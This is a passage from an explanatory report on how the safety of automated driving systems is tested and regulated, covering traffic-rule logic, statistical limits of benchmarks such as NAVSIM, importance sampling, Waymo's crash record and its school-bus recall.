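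Most of the regulation's requirements apply to the manufacturer. UN News (2026) lists an audited safety management system, on-board data recording, monitoring after deployment and test environments that meet strict credibility criteria. A parallel set of global rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world testing and a documented safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A NAVSIM score could be a small part of that evidence, but a Bench2Drive result would be hard to defend if the default controller had replaced much of the planner's steering.

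The regulation is not yet in force, and the UK Government expects it to take effect in early 2027. Under the usual procedure for UN vehicle rules, countries have six months to object, and the EU then completes the process by publishing the text in its Official Journal (European Commission, 2025). In September 2026, officials were still revising the guidance on interpreting the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

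The EU already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which a manufacturer must satisfy before selling a new model. As adopted in 2022, they cover automated parking and vehicles that drive in a predefined area or between fixed hubs. Like the British test, they require the vehicle to obey local traffic rules, so a planner approved for one country would need to follow different rules in another.

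### Traffic rules as logic

To score a plan against traffic law, a benchmark needs the law in a form that a computer can check. Halder and colleagues use signal temporal logic, which describes how conditions must hold over time. For example,

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{over the line} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,8]}\ \text{in lane}\big)$$

means that whenever the car is over the line, it must be back in its lane within 8 seconds. $\mathbf{G}$ stands for "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", here with time measured in seconds. The logic also provides a measure of how far a plan is from breaking a rule. If the rule is a gap of 1.5 metres, a plan that leaves 2 metres gets +0.5 and one that leaves 1 metre gets −0.5. Halder and colleagues developed a version that combines how badly a plan breaks a rule with how long it does so.

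Translating the law is slow because legal texts are often vague. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) converts written traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements for particular situations from laws and regulations. Rules that rarely apply, such as stopping for a school bus, also need to be translated.

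*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving model on three checks based on the Highway Code: a safe speed, a safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. A separate vision-language model lists facts from the camera image, such as "wet road" or "pedestrian crossing", and a logic program uses them to decide which rules apply. For speed, the program takes the lowest limit that the road layout, other road users, weather or visibility calls for.

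The model was first trained by imitation on about 20,000 CARLA images, then by reinforcement learning with four candidate actions per image. Each action scored +1 for every applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for every one it violated. The reward was the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for the share of rules satisfied, minus the squared distance from the demonstrated action.

| Result on about 3,600 held-out images | Imitation only | Best version after reinforcement |
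|---|---|---|
| Rule checks passed | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Score for giving way (−1 to +1) | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Score for following distance | +0.75 | +0.80 |
| Safe speed on icy roads, checks passed | 43.6% | 100% |

After training by imitation alone, the model never slowed down when it should have given way, yet it passed 92.9% of all checks. An overall pass rate can hide a complete failure on one rule. The demonstrations may explain this failure, because they came from a program that reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead and may rarely have slowed for people waiting to cross. Dagda and colleagues attribute the failures on icy roads to demonstrations that broke the speed rule themselves.

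The reward is still a weighted sum, so the credit a car gets for keeping to a safe speed cancels out the penalty for failing to give way to a pedestrian. The reward also has no term for finishing the journey. The best version braked in 38.7% of straight driving, compared with about 30% for the others, and some of that braking may be unnecessary.

Dagda and colleagues used the same checks for training and testing, so the results show that the model learned the checks, including any mistakes in them. If the vision-language model fails to detect a pedestrian, the rule about giving way doesn't apply and the car receives no penalty. They tested only on recorded CARLA images and plan closed-loop tests next.

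## How much driving would show that a model is safe?

To show that its car is at least as safe as a careful human driver, a manufacturer needs evidence about rare failures. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, or 1.9 per million miles, according to national figures that Waymo cites. A planner could pass every scene in a benchmark and still crash far more often than that.

### The rule of three

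Suppose a planner drives through $n$ test scenes without failing. Its true chance of failing in a scene, $p$, may still be above zero. If the scenes are independent, a planner with failure rate $p$ gets through all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

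The last step uses $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, which gives the rule of three its name. Any failure rate above $3/n$ would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

NAVSIM's test set has 12,146 scenes, so a perfect result would rule out only failure rates above about one in 4,050 scenes. Each scene lasts four seconds, which makes that one failure per 4.5 hours of driving. Someone who drove an hour a day could have a failure every week. Current planners are nowhere near a perfect result. The standard version of FPD-Drive, which fails in 1.35% of scenes, has a failure about every five minutes. (These failures include leaving the road as well as crashes.)

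The rule assumes the scenes are independent random samples of the driving the planner will do. But several scenes can come from the same drive, and a planner that misreads one junction may fail in all of them. If the scenes came in groups of ten that passed or failed together, the test would contain only about 1,215 independent results, and even a perfect score would be consistent with a failure every 27 minutes.

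NAVSIM's scenes are not a random sample either. Its designers removed easy scenes, but they also removed scenes in which the human driver scored badly, and those may have been among the hardest. A planner's failure rate on ordinary trips could therefore be higher or lower than on the test. Developers also choose between versions of a planner by comparing the versions' scores, which makes a perfect score more likely to be due to luck.

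### How many miles without a death?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to miles instead of scenes. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

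Testing for more common outcomes takes much less driving. The table applies the formula to rates from Kalra and Paddock, Waymo, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The local rates exclude freeways.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death, whole US, 2013 | 0.0109 | 275 million |
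| Vehicle in a fatal crash, Waymo's cities | 0.022 | 136 million |
| Vehicle in a crash with a serious injury or death, Waymo's cities | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Reported injury, whole US, 2013 | 0.77 | 3.9 million |
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash, Waymo's cities | 4.06 | 740,000 |

Even the last row amounts to about 30,000 hours at 25 mph, or 2,200 times the length of NAVSIM's test.

The US death rate has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At those rates, the distance needed would be roughly 210 to 270 million miles.

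These distances are minimums because they assume that nothing goes wrong. A single death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects to another RAND estimate, that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers. The estimate approximates the number of crashes with a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection is reasonable for some mileage estimates but hardly affects RAND's. A fleet 20% safer than drivers in 2013 would have about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, and Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only above 30 deaths. The estimate of 275 million miles doesn't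 use the approximation.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the car stays the same. Developers often change their software, and a new version may introduce faults. Strictly speaking, each release would have to start again from zero miles, and nobody could drive 275 million miles between updates.

### Searching for rare events

Benchmark designers can instead collect rare events, so that a short test includes many of them. Xu and colleagues built WOD-E2E this way. They used hand-written rules and AI models to search 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for 11 categories of situation, such as construction, debris and vehicles cutting in. After human review, they kept about 0.03% of those miles, or roughly 2,000.

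This is a good way to find situations that a planner handles badly, but it does not give a failure rate. The overall rate has two parts:

$$\lambda = w\,\lambda_{\text{hard}} + (1-w)\,\lambda_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of all driving that is hard, and each $\lambda$ is a failure rate per mile. If a planner failed once every 20 hard miles and $w$ were 0.03%, the hard miles would contribute one failure per 67,000 miles of driving. But the planner may also fail in ordinary traffic. To show that ordinary miles contribute no more failures than hard ones, its developers would need to drive about 200,000 ordinary miles without a failure.

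The share $w$ is uncertain too. The search relies on software that detects and tracks objects, and a planner may well miss the same hazards that this software misses. WOD-E2E's main score, the Rater Feedback Score, does not count failures.

### Turning hard cases into a failure rate

Importance sampling is the standard way to recover a rate from a test that contains too many rare events. The tester simulates dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

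$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

Here, $f(x_i)$ is the probability of situation $x_i$ on real roads, and $g(x_i)$ is its probability in the test. The bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out at the last moment once in every 100,000 trips through a junction. A tester runs 1,000 simulated trips and makes a pedestrian step out in half of them. Each failure with a pedestrian then has a weight of 1/50,000. If the planner fails in 20 of those 500 trips, the estimated failure rate is 20/1,000 × 1/50,000, or one in 2.5 million trips. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about 50 million simulated trips to see 20 such failures.

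Importance sampling reduces the number of trips needed only if the tester knows where the failures are. Suppose the planner passed all of the other 500 trips, in which no pedestrian stepped out. By the rule of three, it could still fail in up to 0.6% of such trips, which is 15,000 times the estimated rate. Importance sampling therefore measures one kind of failure very efficiently but provides almost no information about other kinds.

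The tester also has to know how often the situation occurs on real roads. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as assumed, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate leaves out any hazard that nobody thought to simulate. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned, the simulator must also be realistic for the particular policy under test.

A related method, called splitting, breaks a rare crash into more common stages. The tester might estimate how often the car gets within two seconds of a collision, how often it then gets within one second, and how often it then collides. If each stage has a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of a crash is 1 in a million, and a few thousand runs may be enough to estimate it. But a planner that fails to detect a pedestrian may drive normally until it hits them, so its near misses give little warning of such a crash.

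Developers can also replay real crashes in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but reconstructing human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

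### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo's cars have now driven enough on real roads to be compared directly with human drivers, at least for crashes that are not fatal. By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in them. Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must send to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It takes human crashes from police records in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, it also raises human drivers' injury crash rate to include them.

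The latest peer-reviewed paper using this method, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo gives its main result as 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS checked the result with a different method. They read reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. This removed most of the minor scrapes that companies have to report but human drivers usually don't. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes another study, which compared insurance claims.

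| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | 79% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues, preprint | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

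These studies cover many of the same miles and all depend on Waymo's own mileage figures. But they count crashes in different ways and all find large reductions, so a mistake in one method is unlikely to explain the result. In Teoh and colleagues' study, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in police-reportable crashes is 60% to 75%.

There is less evidence for particular places and types of road user. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this is based on only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes. Waymo's larger dataset shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, so the 19% figure was probably due to chance.

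Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. In the police-reportable driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, nearly half of the Waymo cars had nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. Empty cars explain only part of the difference, though, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any car's airbag deployed, and airbags deploy whether or not the Waymo is empty.

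Beating the average human driver is easier than matching the careful and competent driver that British and UN rules describe. The comparison also covers only surface streets, although Waymo now drives on freeways too.

It is still unknown whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about one during the 50 million miles of the study. It was in none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have been in none about a third of the time. Waymo has since driven much further, but it does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category and says it has too few miles to test for a difference.

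### The school-bus recall

A driving system can have a good crash record and still repeatedly break a rule that rarely applies. In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove past it while children could still be crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. Waymo had designed the system to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, and afterwards a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the system classified it as blocking the bus. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and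 no collisions.

Waymo's system is therefore not a pure imitation policy. The fault arose from the interaction between a feature designed by engineers and a new prediction method. The case is therefore evidence about how well a developer can verify that a car obeys a rule that rarely applies, rather than about whether imitation works.

Ordinary driving is a slow way to do that. The citations date from 25 September to 14 November. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week at the time, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a developer would have had to test the new release for about 3.5 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. Some violations probably drew no citation, so the distance needed may be shorter. None of these events appears in the crash statistics, because the cars hit nobody.

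The problem continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Testing the driving software alone would not have caught this failure, because the remote worker was part of the decision.

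On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the update failed. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

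Incidents continued after the update, so it did not end the violations, but their timing does not show whether it helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone. Most incidents could therefore fall after the update even if each encounter with a school bus had become much safer.

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is also hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and many violations go unrecorded. The number of stopped school buses its cars have encountered would be more useful. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, if the encounters were varied and the software stayed the same.

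Rare situations other than school buses have also caused recalls. On 30 November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two more, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and others had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.
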